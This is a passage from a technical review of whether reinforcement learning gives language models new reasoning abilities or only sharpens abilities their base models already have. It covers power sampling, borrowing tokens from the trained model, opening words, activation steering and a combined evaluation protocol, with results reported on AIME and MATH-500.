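The coverage result is weaker than the accuracy result because the base model already solved 98 of the 100 problems in that test. Training could have added at most two, so the test could show a loss of coverage but hardly an expansion. Chaudhry also used a harder set, with longer chains and wider ranges of numbers. The base model succeeded in only 17.3% of sampled attempts on that set, and GRPO raised this to between 31% and 35%, but Chaudhry measured pass@64 only on the easier set.

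## Borrowing single tokens from the trained model

Researchers can also look for a skill in the base model by keeping its weights fixed, changing only how it generates text, and measuring how much of the trained model's gain this recovers. If a better sampling procedure recovers the whole gain without help from the trained model, the base model already had what it needed. If the procedure needs help, the kind and amount of help narrow down what training added.

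### Sampling from a sharpened distribution

Karan and Du (2025), in *Reasoning with Sampling*, tried to match reinforcement learning without any help. They sample whole answers from the power distribution, which raises the base model's probability for each answer to a power α:

q(y) ∝ p₀(y)^α

With α = 4, their usual setting, an answer that was twice as likely as another becomes 16 times as likely. The method uses no answer key, so it depends on the model's more likely answers being correct more often.

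The power distribution is a case of the earlier reweighting formula, in which the best policy is p₀(y) · exp(R(y)/β). Talwar, Nemeth and Moss (2026), in *A Critical Look at Power Sampling When Test-Time Sharpening LLMs*, show that the formula gives this distribution when the reward R(y) is β(α − 1) · log p₀(y). Power sampling therefore targets the distribution that ideal reinforcement learning would produce if the reward were the model's own confidence.

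Lowering the temperature also favours likely text, but it does so one token at a time. Suppose a model has three possible answers to a problem. One starts with "Let" and has a probability of 40%, and two start with "Since" and have 30% each. At a temperature of 1/4, the sampler compares the first words, 0.4⁴ against 0.6⁴, and picks "Let" only 16% of the time. Sampling from the power distribution with α = 4 compares whole answers, 0.4⁴ against 0.3⁴ + 0.3⁴, and picks "Let" 61% of the time. A low temperature can thus make a model choose a common opening even when no single answer that follows it is especially likely.

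Nobody can compute the power distribution exactly, because that would require a sum over every possible answer. Karan and Du approximate it with the Metropolis–Hastings algorithm. The model writes a block of 192 tokens. The program then picks a random position in the text so far, has the model rewrite everything after it, and accepts the new version with probability

min( 1, [p₀(new)^α · g(old)] / [p₀(old)^α · g(new)] )

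Here g(new) is the chance that the rewriting step turns the old version into the new one, and g(old) is the chance of the reverse. After ten such steps the model moves on to the next block, up to a limit of 3,072 tokens. On MATH500 the procedure generates about nine times as many tokens as ordinary sampling.

These are the single-attempt scores for Qwen2.5-Math-7B, in percent. HumanEval is the set of programming problems from the Codex paper.

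| Method | MATH500 | HumanEval | GPQA Diamond |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary sampling | 49.6 | 32.9 | 27.8 |
| Low temperature | 69.0 | 51.2 | 35.3 |
| Power sampling | 74.8 | 57.3 | 38.9 |
| GRPO, trained on mathematics | 78.5 | 53.7 | 39.9 |

Power sampling came within four points of GRPO on mathematics and beat it on code. Given many attempts per problem on MATH500, it also solved more problems than GRPO and about as many as the base model. However, low temperature alone accounted for 19.4 of the 25.2 points that power sampling gained on MATH500. Its 60-point lead over GRPO on HumanEval with Phi-3.5-mini owes a lot to GRPO's poor performance, since GRPO had lowered that model's score from 21.3% to 13.4%.

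### Doubts about the sharpened target

Talwar and colleagues accept that power sampling raises scores but doubt that the power distribution is the reason. When they ran the algorithm with large values of α, it accepted almost any rewrite that was more probable than the current answer and then got stuck. A newer version keeps 64 partial answers in parallel and copies the promising ones. By the end of one run, its 64 answers had only six distinct beginnings. A simple rule that periodically kept the most likely partial answers largely reproduced the gains.

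They also fine-tuned models to match the power distribution directly. These models came much closer to it than the samplers had, but the gains were noisy and appeared only for some models and tasks. Modest fine-tuning of this kind raised pass@k even though the only reward was the base model's own confidence, so pass@k can rise without any new information in the training signal.

Sharpening can also make a model worse. If a model gives the correct answer to a problem 40% of the time and a single wrong answer 60% of the time, α = 4 lowers the chance of the correct one to 16%. *Adaptive Power Sampling for LLM Reasoning* (2026) therefore varies α from question to question. It estimates whether the model tends to give correct answers higher probability than wrong ones by checking how closely the model's confidence follows the agreement among its answers. A later paper that shares Karan and Du's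 main title, *Reasoning with Sampling* (2026), rewrites from positions where the model is uncertain instead of from random ones and reports better results. When power sampling fails to recover a gain, the base model may still have the skill, and the sampler may have failed to bring it out.

### Measuring how much of the gain returns

Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, compared power sampling with several other interventions on the same problems. They trained Qwen3-4B-Base with GRPO on about 17,000 mathematics problems, after removing any that duplicated AIME 2022 or 2023 problems, and tested it on the 120 AIME problems from 2022 to 2025. With 16 attempts per problem, reinforcement learning raised pass@1 from 10.00% to 19.32%.

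They score each intervention by its recovery rate:

recovery rate = (pass@1 with the intervention − base pass@1) / (RL pass@1 − base pass@1)

An intervention that reaches 14.66% has a recovery rate of 50%. The recovery rates of different interventions can't be added together, because two interventions may fix the same failures.

Power sampling helped little on AIME. Its scores over the 120 problems work out to 10.9%, compared with 9.9% for ordinary sampling in the same runs and 11.7% when the model always chose its most likely token. With the larger Qwen3-8B-Base, it did slightly worse than ordinary sampling. On MATH-500, power sampling raised the scores of three base models by 2.35 to 3.50 points, or 18% to 27% of the gain from reinforcement learning.

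This effect is smaller than Karan and Du's 25 points, partly because Zhang and colleagues used a stricter baseline, ordinary sampling at a temperature of 0.6. Karan and Du's power sampling beat low-temperature sampling by only 3 to 8 points on MATH500. For Qwen3-4B-Base, the gain on MATH500 came from greater reliability. With eight attempts per problem, power sampling solved 400 of the 500 problems and ordinary sampling solved 408.

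The sampler also worked poorly on long answers. The share of AIME answers that ended in repetition rose from 6.7% to 13.1%, probably because the model assigns repetitive text a high probability. Zhang and colleagues allowed 8,192 tokens but kept 16 blocks and ten rewrites per block, so each rewrite had more text to improve than in Karan and Du's experiments. The AIME result is evidence against this sampler at this setting, and weaker evidence about what the base model can do.

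### Taking one token in twenty-five

Zhang and colleagues then used a hybrid procedure that compares the base and trained models' most likely next tokens, given the same text. If the two tokens differ, the procedure uses the trained model's token. If they match, it samples the next token from the base model as usual. The trained model supplied about 4% of the tokens.

| How the base model generates | pass@1 | Recovery rate | pass@16 |
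|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary sampling | 10.00% | 0% | 30.00% |
| First word "Alright" | 13.23% | 35% | 35.00% |
| "Alright", then its own top token at disagreements | 14.74% | 51% | 36.67% |
| Trained model's top token at disagreements | 18.44% | 90.5% | 43.33% |
| Trained model alone, for comparison | 19.32% | 100% | 40.00% |

The 95% interval for the hybrid's recovery rate is 77% to 109%. On MATH-500, the same procedure recovered between 86.5% and 106.6% of the gain for three model pairs.

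At a disagreement, the hybrid picks one token instead of sampling at random, which might help whichever model chose the token. The third row controls for this by using the base model's own top token, which gained only 1.5 points over forcing "Alright". The full hybrid, which also always began with "Alright", gained 5.2. Most of the benefit after the first word therefore came from the trained model's choice of token.

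The base model's uncertainty is a good guide to where those choices fall. If one picks a position from the 10% where the two models' probabilities differ most, and another from the rest, the base model is more uncertain at the first about 95% of the time. But when Zhang and colleagues applied power sampling only at positions of this kind, the score was 9.84%. The base model's difficulty is in choosing what to write at the important positions, which are fairly easy to find.

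*Reasoning Can Be Restored by Correcting a Few Decision Tokens* (2026) reports that replacing about 4% of tokens, at positions where a base model and a reasoning model disagreed strongly, worked better than replacing 25% at random positions or the first 25% of the answer. Extra text from a stronger model is therefore not enough to explain the gain.

### The first word

The single word "Alright" recovered a third of the gain, although it contains no mathematics. Wang, Dravid and colleagues (2026), in *Base Models Can Reason By Taking a Cue From Training Data*, found larger effects on MATH-500. Starting every answer with "Alright" and a comma raised Qwen3-14B from 72% to 87%, about the same as its trained version. A full stop, two line breaks and "Okay" raised Olmo-3-7B from 42% to 78%, compared with 75% after reinforcement learning.

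They found these openings without an answer key. For each model, they listed 20 openings that it was already likely to write, used each one to start 16 answers to each of 30 practice problems, and chose the opening whose answers agreed most often. Reinforcement learning had independently made the same openings common. It raised the probability that Qwen3-14B would start with "Alright" from 4% to 58%. At 4%, the word would appear at least once in 64 attempts about 93% of the time, so this part of the change is reweighting.

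"Okay" opens 83% of the synthetic reasoning examples in Olmo's training data. Wang and colleagues replaced "okay" with "chicken" throughout a 10-billion-token training mixture and repeated that stage of training. Starting answers with "Chicken" then gave 37.2% on MATH-500, up from 2.4% without the replacement and close to the 38.3% for "Okay". The opening word appears to steer the model towards one kind of document it has learned to continue. In Zhang and colleagues' experiment, it may also repair formatting, since the base model's preferred first token was often "Assistant", a leftover from the chat template.

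It isn't settled why the first word matched reinforcement learning in one study and recovered only 35% in the other. AIME is harder than MATH-500, but Wang and colleagues also report a match for Qwen3-14B on AIME 2024. They allowed answers almost four times as long as Zhang and colleagues did. They also trained Qwen3-14B for 300 steps on the MATH training set, whereas Zhang and colleagues trained a smaller model for 460 steps on a different, larger collection. The recovery rate is measured against the trained model, so a modest training run is easier to match.

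### What the borrowed tokens do

Zhang and colleagues examined 19 AIME problems that the base model failed in all 16 attempts and the hybrid solved at least once. The successful answers contained 9,099 borrowed tokens that changed the text. About three quarters of these were ordinary wording changes. Openings and words of doubt such as "Wait" made up only 2.6%.

One problem from AIME 2025 asks how many pairs of whole numbers x and y between −100 and 100 satisfy

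12x² − xy − 6y² = 0

The left side factors into (3x + 2y)(4x − 3y), which gives two families of solutions, with 67 and 51 pairs. The pair (0, 0) belongs to both, so the answer is 67 + 51 − 1 = 117. The base model never gave that answer in 16 attempts, though two ended at 118. The hybrid's answer also reached 118. At that point the base model's most likely next token would have started a new section, but the trained model's token was "Wait". The base model then wrote most of the check for overlap itself and corrected the total.

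The base model could evidently carry out the check once something prompted it. It chose badly at 118, but 14 of its 16 attempts never got that far. The answer with the "Wait" contained 84 borrowed tokens, and some of the earlier ones may have been needed to reach 118. The hybrid can improve both which states the model reaches and what it chooses there.

Borrowing a "Wait" from the trained model doesn't always correct an error. On the AIME 2024 problem about a rhombus and a hyperbola, the hybrid's solution assumed that the diagonals lie on the axes. A borrowed "Wait" led to text that correctly questioned this assumption, but the solution still relied on it and reached the wrong answer.

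Inserting words of doubt by rule was harmful. A rule that forced "Wait" whenever the base model began a new section right after a formula lowered pass@1 to 4.48%. Another rule forced the word whenever it was among the five most likely tokens, and all 282 answers with six or more insertions were wrong. The trained model uses "Wait" nearly six times per answer on average, so the word's usefulness can't come from its frequency.

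### More problems solved than by either model

The hybrid also solved more problems than the trained model when both had many attempts. These are the percentage scores for Qwen3-4B on the 120 AIME problems in a separate, larger run.

| Model | pass@1 | pass@16 | pass@64 | pass@256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 10.3 | 31.0 | 43.3 | 61.6 |
| Trained | 19.8 | 39.4 | 51.9 | 61.4 |
| Hybrid | 19.0 | 41.7 | 54.7 | 67.5 |

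The base model caught up with the trained model at 256 attempts, as Yue and colleagues would expect. The hybrid was 6.1 points ahead of the trained model (95% interval 0.8 to 11.0). Its lead over the base model was almost as large, but the interval for that lead includes zero.

Zhang and colleagues tested whether choosing one model to write each whole answer would do as well as the hybrid. The trained model wrote the answer with probability 92% and the base model wrote it otherwise, which gave the same pass@1 as the hybrid. This method solved 61.45% of problems within 256 attempts, fewer than the hybrid, so the hybrid's advantage came from combining the models within an answer. The two methods had the same number of attempts but not the same compute, because the hybrid runs both models at every token.

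This result complicates the use of pass@k to judge what training added. The trained model's coverage was no better than the base model's, yet its token choices helped another generator cover more problems. Training may have made useful decisions more likely while making the answers less varied. In 16 attempts, the trained model wrote an average of 3.2 different openings, the hybrid 9.7 and the base model 15.6. Zhang and colleagues caution that they haven't shown that the loss of variety caused the loss of coverage, or that training created solutions the base model couldn't write.

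They also show that such a comparison can easily mislead. The hybrid solved eight problems that neither model had solved in 16 attempts, and its success rate on those eight was 9.4%. With 256 attempts, the rate fell to 3.6%. They had picked the eight problems because the hybrid did well on them, so part of the first result was luck.

### Swapping tokens in both directions

Earlier in 2026, Meng, Huang and colleagues ran a similar experiment in both directions in *Sparse but Critical*. They put the trained model's tokens into the base model's answers, and the base model's tokens into the trained model's. They swapped a token wherever the two models' next-token probabilities differed by more than a set amount. The base model was Qwen2.5-32B, and they used two trained versions of it, the stronger DAPO model and the weaker SimpleRL model. The table gives results on AIME 2024 and counts only swaps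 that changed the token.

| Main model | Source of swapped tokens | Swapped tokens per answer | Accuracy before → after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base | SimpleRL | 38 (3.9%) | 8% → over 25% |
| SimpleRL | Base | 29 (5%) | 26% → about 8% |
| Base | DAPO | 280 (7.8%) | 8% → over 44% |
| DAPO | Base | 173 (10.1%) | 45% → about 8% |

The reverse swaps show that the trained models lose their gain without these choices, even when they write the rest of the text. The stronger model needed many more swaps in both directions.

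Meng and colleagues also limited the number of swaps and then let the base model finish alone. This comes closer to separating the two bottlenecks, because the first few borrowed tokens put the base model into a state it might not have reached, and its accuracy from there shows how well it chooses without help. Accuracy rose gradually with the number of swaps, and even the first few helped. Better early states therefore explain part of the gain, but the base model still needed help with later choices. The experiment is like exchanging search plans between agents, but on a finer scale, within a single answer.

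### Common tokens and unreachable solutions

The difference between the models may be larger than "4% of tokens" suggests. Answers from Zhang and colleagues' hybrid averaged 6,217 tokens, up from 3,248, so 4% is about 250 tokens per answer. Each of these tokens becomes part of the text that the base model continues.

How much training added depends on how likely the base model was to make the decisive choices by itself. As in the earlier five-step problem, the probabilities multiply. If each token has a 30% chance, the base model will write three particular tokens about once in 37 attempts, but ten only about once in 170,000. If each has a 1% chance, it will write three only once in a million attempts. In 256 attempts, the base model is likely to produce only the first of these combinations.

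Meng and colleagues measured how unlikely the trained models' preferred tokens were under the base model, at positions where the trained and base models clearly differed. More than 80% of the DAPO model's top choices were among the base model's top three, as were over 90% of SimpleRL's. About 5% of DAPO's choices had a base probability below 1%, compared with almost none of SimpleRL's. Meng and colleagues conclude that training mostly reorders plausible candidates, but that the rare promotions of unlikely tokens may still be important.

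If DAPO's 5% share applied to the 280 swapped tokens, each answer would contain about 14 tokens to which the base model gives a probability below 1%. The chance that it would write all 14 would be below 10⁻²⁸. That figure overstates the difficulty, because many of these tokens may be wording choices that another word could replace. Researchers could test whether the gain depends on rare tokens by borrowing only tokens to which the base model gives at least 10%, and then only the rarer ones. If the common tokens recovered the whole gain, the individual choices would be ordinary for the base model, although it might still be unable to produce a long series of them.

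Token replacement also works with distilled models, which may have learned new methods from their teachers. In *Reasoning Can Be Restored by Correcting a Few Decision Tokens*, replacing about 20% of LLaMA-3.1-8B's tokens with those of a distilled version recovered about 91% of the difference in pass@8 between the two models. A high recovery rate therefore does not rule out new knowledge, because the borrowed tokens can convey it.

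Evidence that involves no borrowed tokens avoids this problem. *Rethinking RL for LLM Reasoning* (2026) describes a method that fine-tunes a base model only at positions where the model is uncertain, using good and bad examples from its own rollouts. According to the paper, the resulting model matches or beats reinforcement-learning-trained models on mathematics benchmarks, with a tiny fraction of the training compute. This supports the view that reinforcement learning mainly improves token selection, at least on benchmarks where the base model already produces enough good answers to learn from.

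### Learning when to use a skill

In *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When*, Venhoff, Arcuschin and colleagues (2025) borrowed the timing of the trained model's reasoning steps instead of its tokens. Thinking models are trained to write long reasoning before they answer. The researchers used a small sparse autoencoder to sort the sentences in a thinking model's reasoning into 5 to 15 categories, such as checking a result or setting a subgoal. For each category, they then found a direction in the base model's internal activity that pushes it towards that kind of step.

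During generation, the base model chooses every token while the thinking model processes the same text. When the two models predict different next tokens, the program uses the thinking model's activity to determine the category and adds the matching direction to the base model's activity.

For four models trained by reinforcement learning, with 0.5 to 32 billion parameters, this recovered an average of 76% of the gain on three mathematics benchmarks while steering about 5% to 12% of tokens. For four models distilled by SFT, it recovered only about 8% on average. (The paper's figure of 11% seems to include QwQ-32B, which was trained by SFT and then reinforcement learning.) Venhoff and colleagues conclude that reinforcement learning mainly teaches a model when to use mechanisms it already has, whereas distillation also changes the mechanisms.

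The controls suggest that timing and category both matter. In two of the models trained by reinforcement learning, the full method recovered about 77% on two benchmarks. Choosing categories at random lowered this to between 20% and 28%. Steering at random positions lowered it to 28% in the larger model and below zero in the smaller one. Random directions made both models worse than the base model.

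Recovery was below average for larger models on harder problems. At 32 billion parameters, the method recovered 94% of the gain on GSM8K but 60% on MATH500, leaving 14 points unexplained. The directions also don't come purely from the base model, because the researchers fitted them to predict the thinking model's tokens. They acknowledge that recovery may be low for distilled models because their method failed to find good directions, not because those models have new mechanisms.

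Venhoff and colleagues' conclusion fits the failure of the fixed rules for "Wait", since the base model could write the word and carry out a check, but doing so at the wrong moments didn't help. Zhang and colleagues propose a more direct test that would keep only the borrowed words of doubt, where the trained model placed them, and compare the results with those of a rule that inserts such words equally often.

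## What the designs share and where they disagree

All of these experiments estimate what a model would have done without some part of its training and compare that with what the trained model does. They differ in what they count, how many attempts they allow and which baseline they use. In the table, a false positive is reweighting that looks like expansion, and a false negative is expansion that the evaluator misses.

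| Design | Counts | Usual budget | Compared with | Sign of expansion | Common false positive | Common false negative |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Repeated sampling | Problems with a correct answer | 128–1,024 attempts | Base model, same number of attempts | Trained model still ahead at the largest k | Base model's successes too rare to appear at that k | Lucky guesses by the base model |
| Judged reasoning | Correct answers with sound reasoning | Up to 1,024 attempts | Base model, same judge | Trained model still ahead at the largest k | Judge rejects the base model's few sound solutions | Judge accepts the base model's flawed solutions |
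| Gains and losses | Individual problems | 64–8,192 attempts | Base model, run twice | More gains than in the rerun | Rare successes that became frequent | Problems the base model "solved" by guessing |
| Poor training signals | Test scores | One or more training runs per signal | Same model trained on random, format-only or single-problem rewards | Gain that only the full signal produces | Reweighting that needs an informative reward | Two signals that raise the score equally in different ways |
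| Invented tasks | Problems or checked steps | 128–1,024 attempts | Model before training | Success where the model had none | Old skill hidden by new notation | Rewards too rare for training to start |
| Known pretraining data | Fully checked solutions | 128 attempts | Models with other pretraining mixtures | Success on problems unlike those in pretraining | Small gains per step that multiply | Valid shortcuts that fail the check |
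| Stage order | Accuracy and coverage after each stage | 32–256 attempts | Copies with a stage missing or moved | Coverage that rises only with one particular stage | A teacher's knowledge, or extra compute | A later stage that erases the gain |
| Matched methods | Problems | 64–256 attempts | Same base model and problems, other method | Problems that only one method makes solvable | Narrow demonstrations for the other method | A test with no room for improvement |
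| Borrowed tokens | Tokens | 16–256 attempts | Base model writing alone | Gain that needs tokens the base model almost never picks | Rare wording that has a common equivalent | New knowledge carried by the borrowed tokens |

Sampling the base model more times reveals more of its rare skills but also produces more lucky guesses, so it is most useful when the evaluator also checks the reasoning. Agreement between designs isn't always independent evidence, because repeated sampling, judged reasoning and counts of gains and losses can all use the same attempts. One unlucky run of the base model then distorts all three.

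### One training run with opposite verdicts

Suppose a solution needs three steps, and the base model takes each one with probability 2%. Training raises each probability to 80%. The chance of a complete solution then rises from 0.02³, or 8 in a million, to 0.8³, or 51%.

An evaluator who gives both models 1,024 attempts will almost certainly call this expansion, because the base model has a 0.8% chance of succeeding at least once and the trained model is practically certain to succeed. With a million attempts, the base model would succeed at least once 99.97% of the time, and the same change would count as reweighting.

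An evaluator who looks at single steps would also call it reweighting, because the base model has a 73% chance of finding the third step within 64 attempts if the prompt supplies the first two. Perplexity would also point to reweighting, because three unlikely tokens barely change the average over a long solution.

Under the state-action definition used by Zhao and colleagues, the same training can count as both better selection and new capability. If each step is one action and every answer has three steps, the correct first step makes up 0.67% of all the base model's steps, the correct second step 0.013% and the correct third step 0.00027%. After training, the shares are 27%, 21% and 17%. At a threshold of 0.1%, training reweighted the first step, which was already in the effective support, and brought the other two into it.

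The route that training takes can also matter. A model trained only on 1,000 such three-step problems, with 16 rollouts per problem and 100 passes through the set, will produce about 13 complete solutions in 1.6 million attempts. If the training set also includes problems that need just one of the steps, 28% of the groups of 16 rollouts on those problems will contain a success. The model could then learn the steps separately and combine them later, without first sampling a complete solution to reinforce.

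Li and Liu classify a gain by how training produced it. They would call the same rise from 8 in a million to 51% elicitation if training amplified complete solutions, and discovery if it needed search or rewards for intermediate steps.

### How rare a behaviour can be and still count

The conclusions from 1,024 attempts and from a million differ only in how rare a success can be and still count. Yue and colleagues base their argument on successes within 128 or 1,024 attempts, which are practical numbers for researchers to run. By that standard, the three-step solution was absent before training.

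There is a good argument that the skill was already present in the base model. If each of the three steps involved a choice among 10,000 options, a model choosing at random would find the solution once in a trillion attempts. The base model finds it 8 million times as often, so it must already have learned something relevant. Even very rare successes therefore matter when judging whether a skill came from pretraining or from reinforcement learning.

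However, a success rate of 8 in a million is of little use to anyone running the model. At 3,000 tokens per attempt, each success takes about 375 million tokens on average. The user also needs an automatic checker to find the correct solution among roughly 125,000 wrong ones.

Li and Liu define what is reachable relative to the base model, the decoding method, the evaluation signal and the compute budget. The drawback is that an unchanged model counts as gaining capabilities when computing gets cheaper or somebody writes a better checker.

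Reporting the average number of attempts per success would avoid much of this dispute, because readers could apply their own thresholds. In the example, the average falls from 125,000 to about 2. When the base model never succeeds, the evaluator can report only a lower limit. After 8,192 failures, the average is probably above 2,700.

### Whether a new combination is a new skill

Evaluators who agree on a threshold may still disagree about whether a model gains a new capability when it learns to combine things it could already do. If such combinations never counted as new, training could not add any capability, because every answer consists of tokens the model already had and every proof consists of permitted inferences. Counting every combination would mean that a model that became slightly more careful at addition gained a new capability each time it could finish a longer sum.

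In conference slides from 2025, Yue and colleagues use the 37th move in one of AlphaGo's games as their example of real discovery. They describe it as a groundbreaking strategy that AlphaGo, a Go-playing program, found on its own. Any player could legally have placed a stone on that point, so the novelty was in choosing it in that position. Anyone who dismisses better choices among available options as mere reweighting would have to dismiss this move as well.

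Yue and colleagues think that such discoveries are harder for language models because there are far more possibilities, about 10^10,000 compared with 10^768 for Go. A language model needs its pretrained habits to earn any reward, and attempts that stray far from those habits are mostly nonsense, which training discourages.

Testing the parts of a problem separately can show whether a model got better at the parts or at combining them. Suppose the base model gets each of a problem's three steps right 2% of the time when tested on that step alone, and the trained model does so 80% of the time. If multiplying the three rates gives the observed success rate on the whole problem both before and after training, there is no sign that the model got better at combining the steps.

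Now suppose the base model already gets each step right 90% of the time when asked for that step alone. It should then solve the whole problem 73% of the time, but it does so only 8 times in a million. If training raises the success rate on the whole problem to 51%, the improvement is in combining the steps. As with the string functions, the evaluator should still check whether the base model only needed an instruction to continue through all the steps.

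### A combined protocol

Since the designs have different weaknesses, an evaluator can learn more by applying several of them to the same model. The compute estimates below assume 500 test problems with 256 attempts each, so evaluating one model takes 128,000 attempts. They also assume the first comparison leaves 20 disputed problems, which one model solved and the other didn't.

The 450-step GRPO run by Yue and colleagues generated 460,800 attempts. Generating an attempt and training on it takes about four times as much arithmetic as generating it alone. If attempts in training and evaluation are similar in length, a training run like this takes as much arithmetic as 14 evaluations.

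1. Fix the tasks, the unit of behaviour and the budget before training. Zhao and colleagues recommend settling the task distribution first, then choosing between whole answers and single steps, and only then asking which bottleneck training removed. This stops an evaluator from picking a threshold afterwards to suit a preferred conclusion. The planning costs almost nothing, and evaluating the base and trained models takes 256,000 attempts.

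2. Run the base model again with the same settings. This shows how many gains luck alone would produce, for another 128,000 attempts. Giving both models 8,192 fresh attempts at each disputed problem, to catch rare successes, adds about 328,000.

3. Judge the reasoning behind correct answers to the disputed problems, to rule out lucky guesses. With up to 20 correct answers per problem from each model, and three readings of each, the judge reads at most 2,400 times. People should then check some accepted and some rejected solutions from both models, since either kind of error can change the result. Programs that pass a thorough set of tests can skip this step.

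4. Train the base model on poor signals, such as random rewards and rewards for format alone. This identifies gains that need no information about correct answers. Individual runs can drift by chance, so each signal needs about three runs, and the six runs together cost as much as 11 million attempts. It makes sense to try worked examples in the prompt and different opening words first, at one evaluation each.

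5. Train the base model on the same problems by a second method. A good choice is fine-tuning on the model's own correct answers, selected from as many attempts as reinforcement learning used. This tests whether practice on those problems would have been enough under either method. Pan, Liang and Lin (2026), in *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning*, warn that the algorithm, the selection and labelling of data, and the decoding method all affect how well a reward appears to work, so these should stay the same wherever the methods allow it. If the compute is matched, each repetition costs as much as the original training run. Tuning costs extra.

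6. Change the order of the stages, if there was more than one. This prevents the evaluator from crediting reinforcement learning with something that SFT taught. A developer who ran SFT before reinforcement learning and kept the intermediate checkpoint needs only one more reinforcement learning run, starting from the base model. Applying SFT to the result then gives the reverse order. Tuning each order separately can multiply the cost.

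7. Find out where in the answer the change lies by lending the trained model's tokens to the base model. Borrowing common and rare tokens separately shows whether the gain depends on choices the base model would hardly ever make. For a model with 4 billion parameters, the hybrid procedure used by Zhang and colleagues took 7.3 to 7.9 GPU-hours for 480 answers, or about a minute each. Sixteen answers to each of 20 disputed problems would take around five hours.

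The first three steps need about 712,000 attempts plus the judging, which is less than half the cost of one training run. If they show that a claimed gain came from luck or guessing, the evaluator doesn't need the more expensive steps.

### Which models the evidence covers

Most of the evidence comes from open models with 1 to 14 billion parameters. Qwen2.5 and Qwen3 are used most, followed by Llama 3, and a few results come from OLMo, Gemma, Granite, Mistral and Phi models. The heavy use of Qwen is a weakness because training with random rewards or on a single problem often affected Qwen models differently from others. Most models with fully known pretraining data have 1 billion parameters or fewer. At 32 billion parameters, most results come from Qwen2.5-32B and models trained from it.

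In their slides, Yue and colleagues extend their comparison to models with 72 billion parameters. They also describe a preliminary test of Magistral Medium, a reasoning model that Mistral released in June 2025. They chose it because its reasoning training used only RLVR and it performed close to the best models at the time. As with smaller models, they report that reinforcement learning did not take the model beyond its base. This is useful evidence about scale, but it comes from one model that is now more than a year old.

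Cursor, which makes a code editor, trained its Composer 2 model on a large set of realistic coding tasks. *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) shows that both the average score and the best score among K attempts on held-out tasks rose throughout reinforcement learning. Cursor contrasts this with studies in which only the average rose.

But reweighting can also raise both scores when K is small. To show expansion, Cursor would have to give the model from before reinforcement learning many more attempts and find that it still fell short.

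None of the studies discussed here compares one of the largest commercial models of 2026 with its own base model over hundreds of attempts. Outsiders usually can't make this comparison because they would need the checkpoint from just before reinforcement learning, which companies seldom release for their best models. Even when a base model is public, the best-known trained version may be the wrong one to compare it with. DeepSeek used both SFT and reinforcement learning to make R1, so a test of reinforcement learning alone should use R1-Zero, which DeepSeek trained without SFT.
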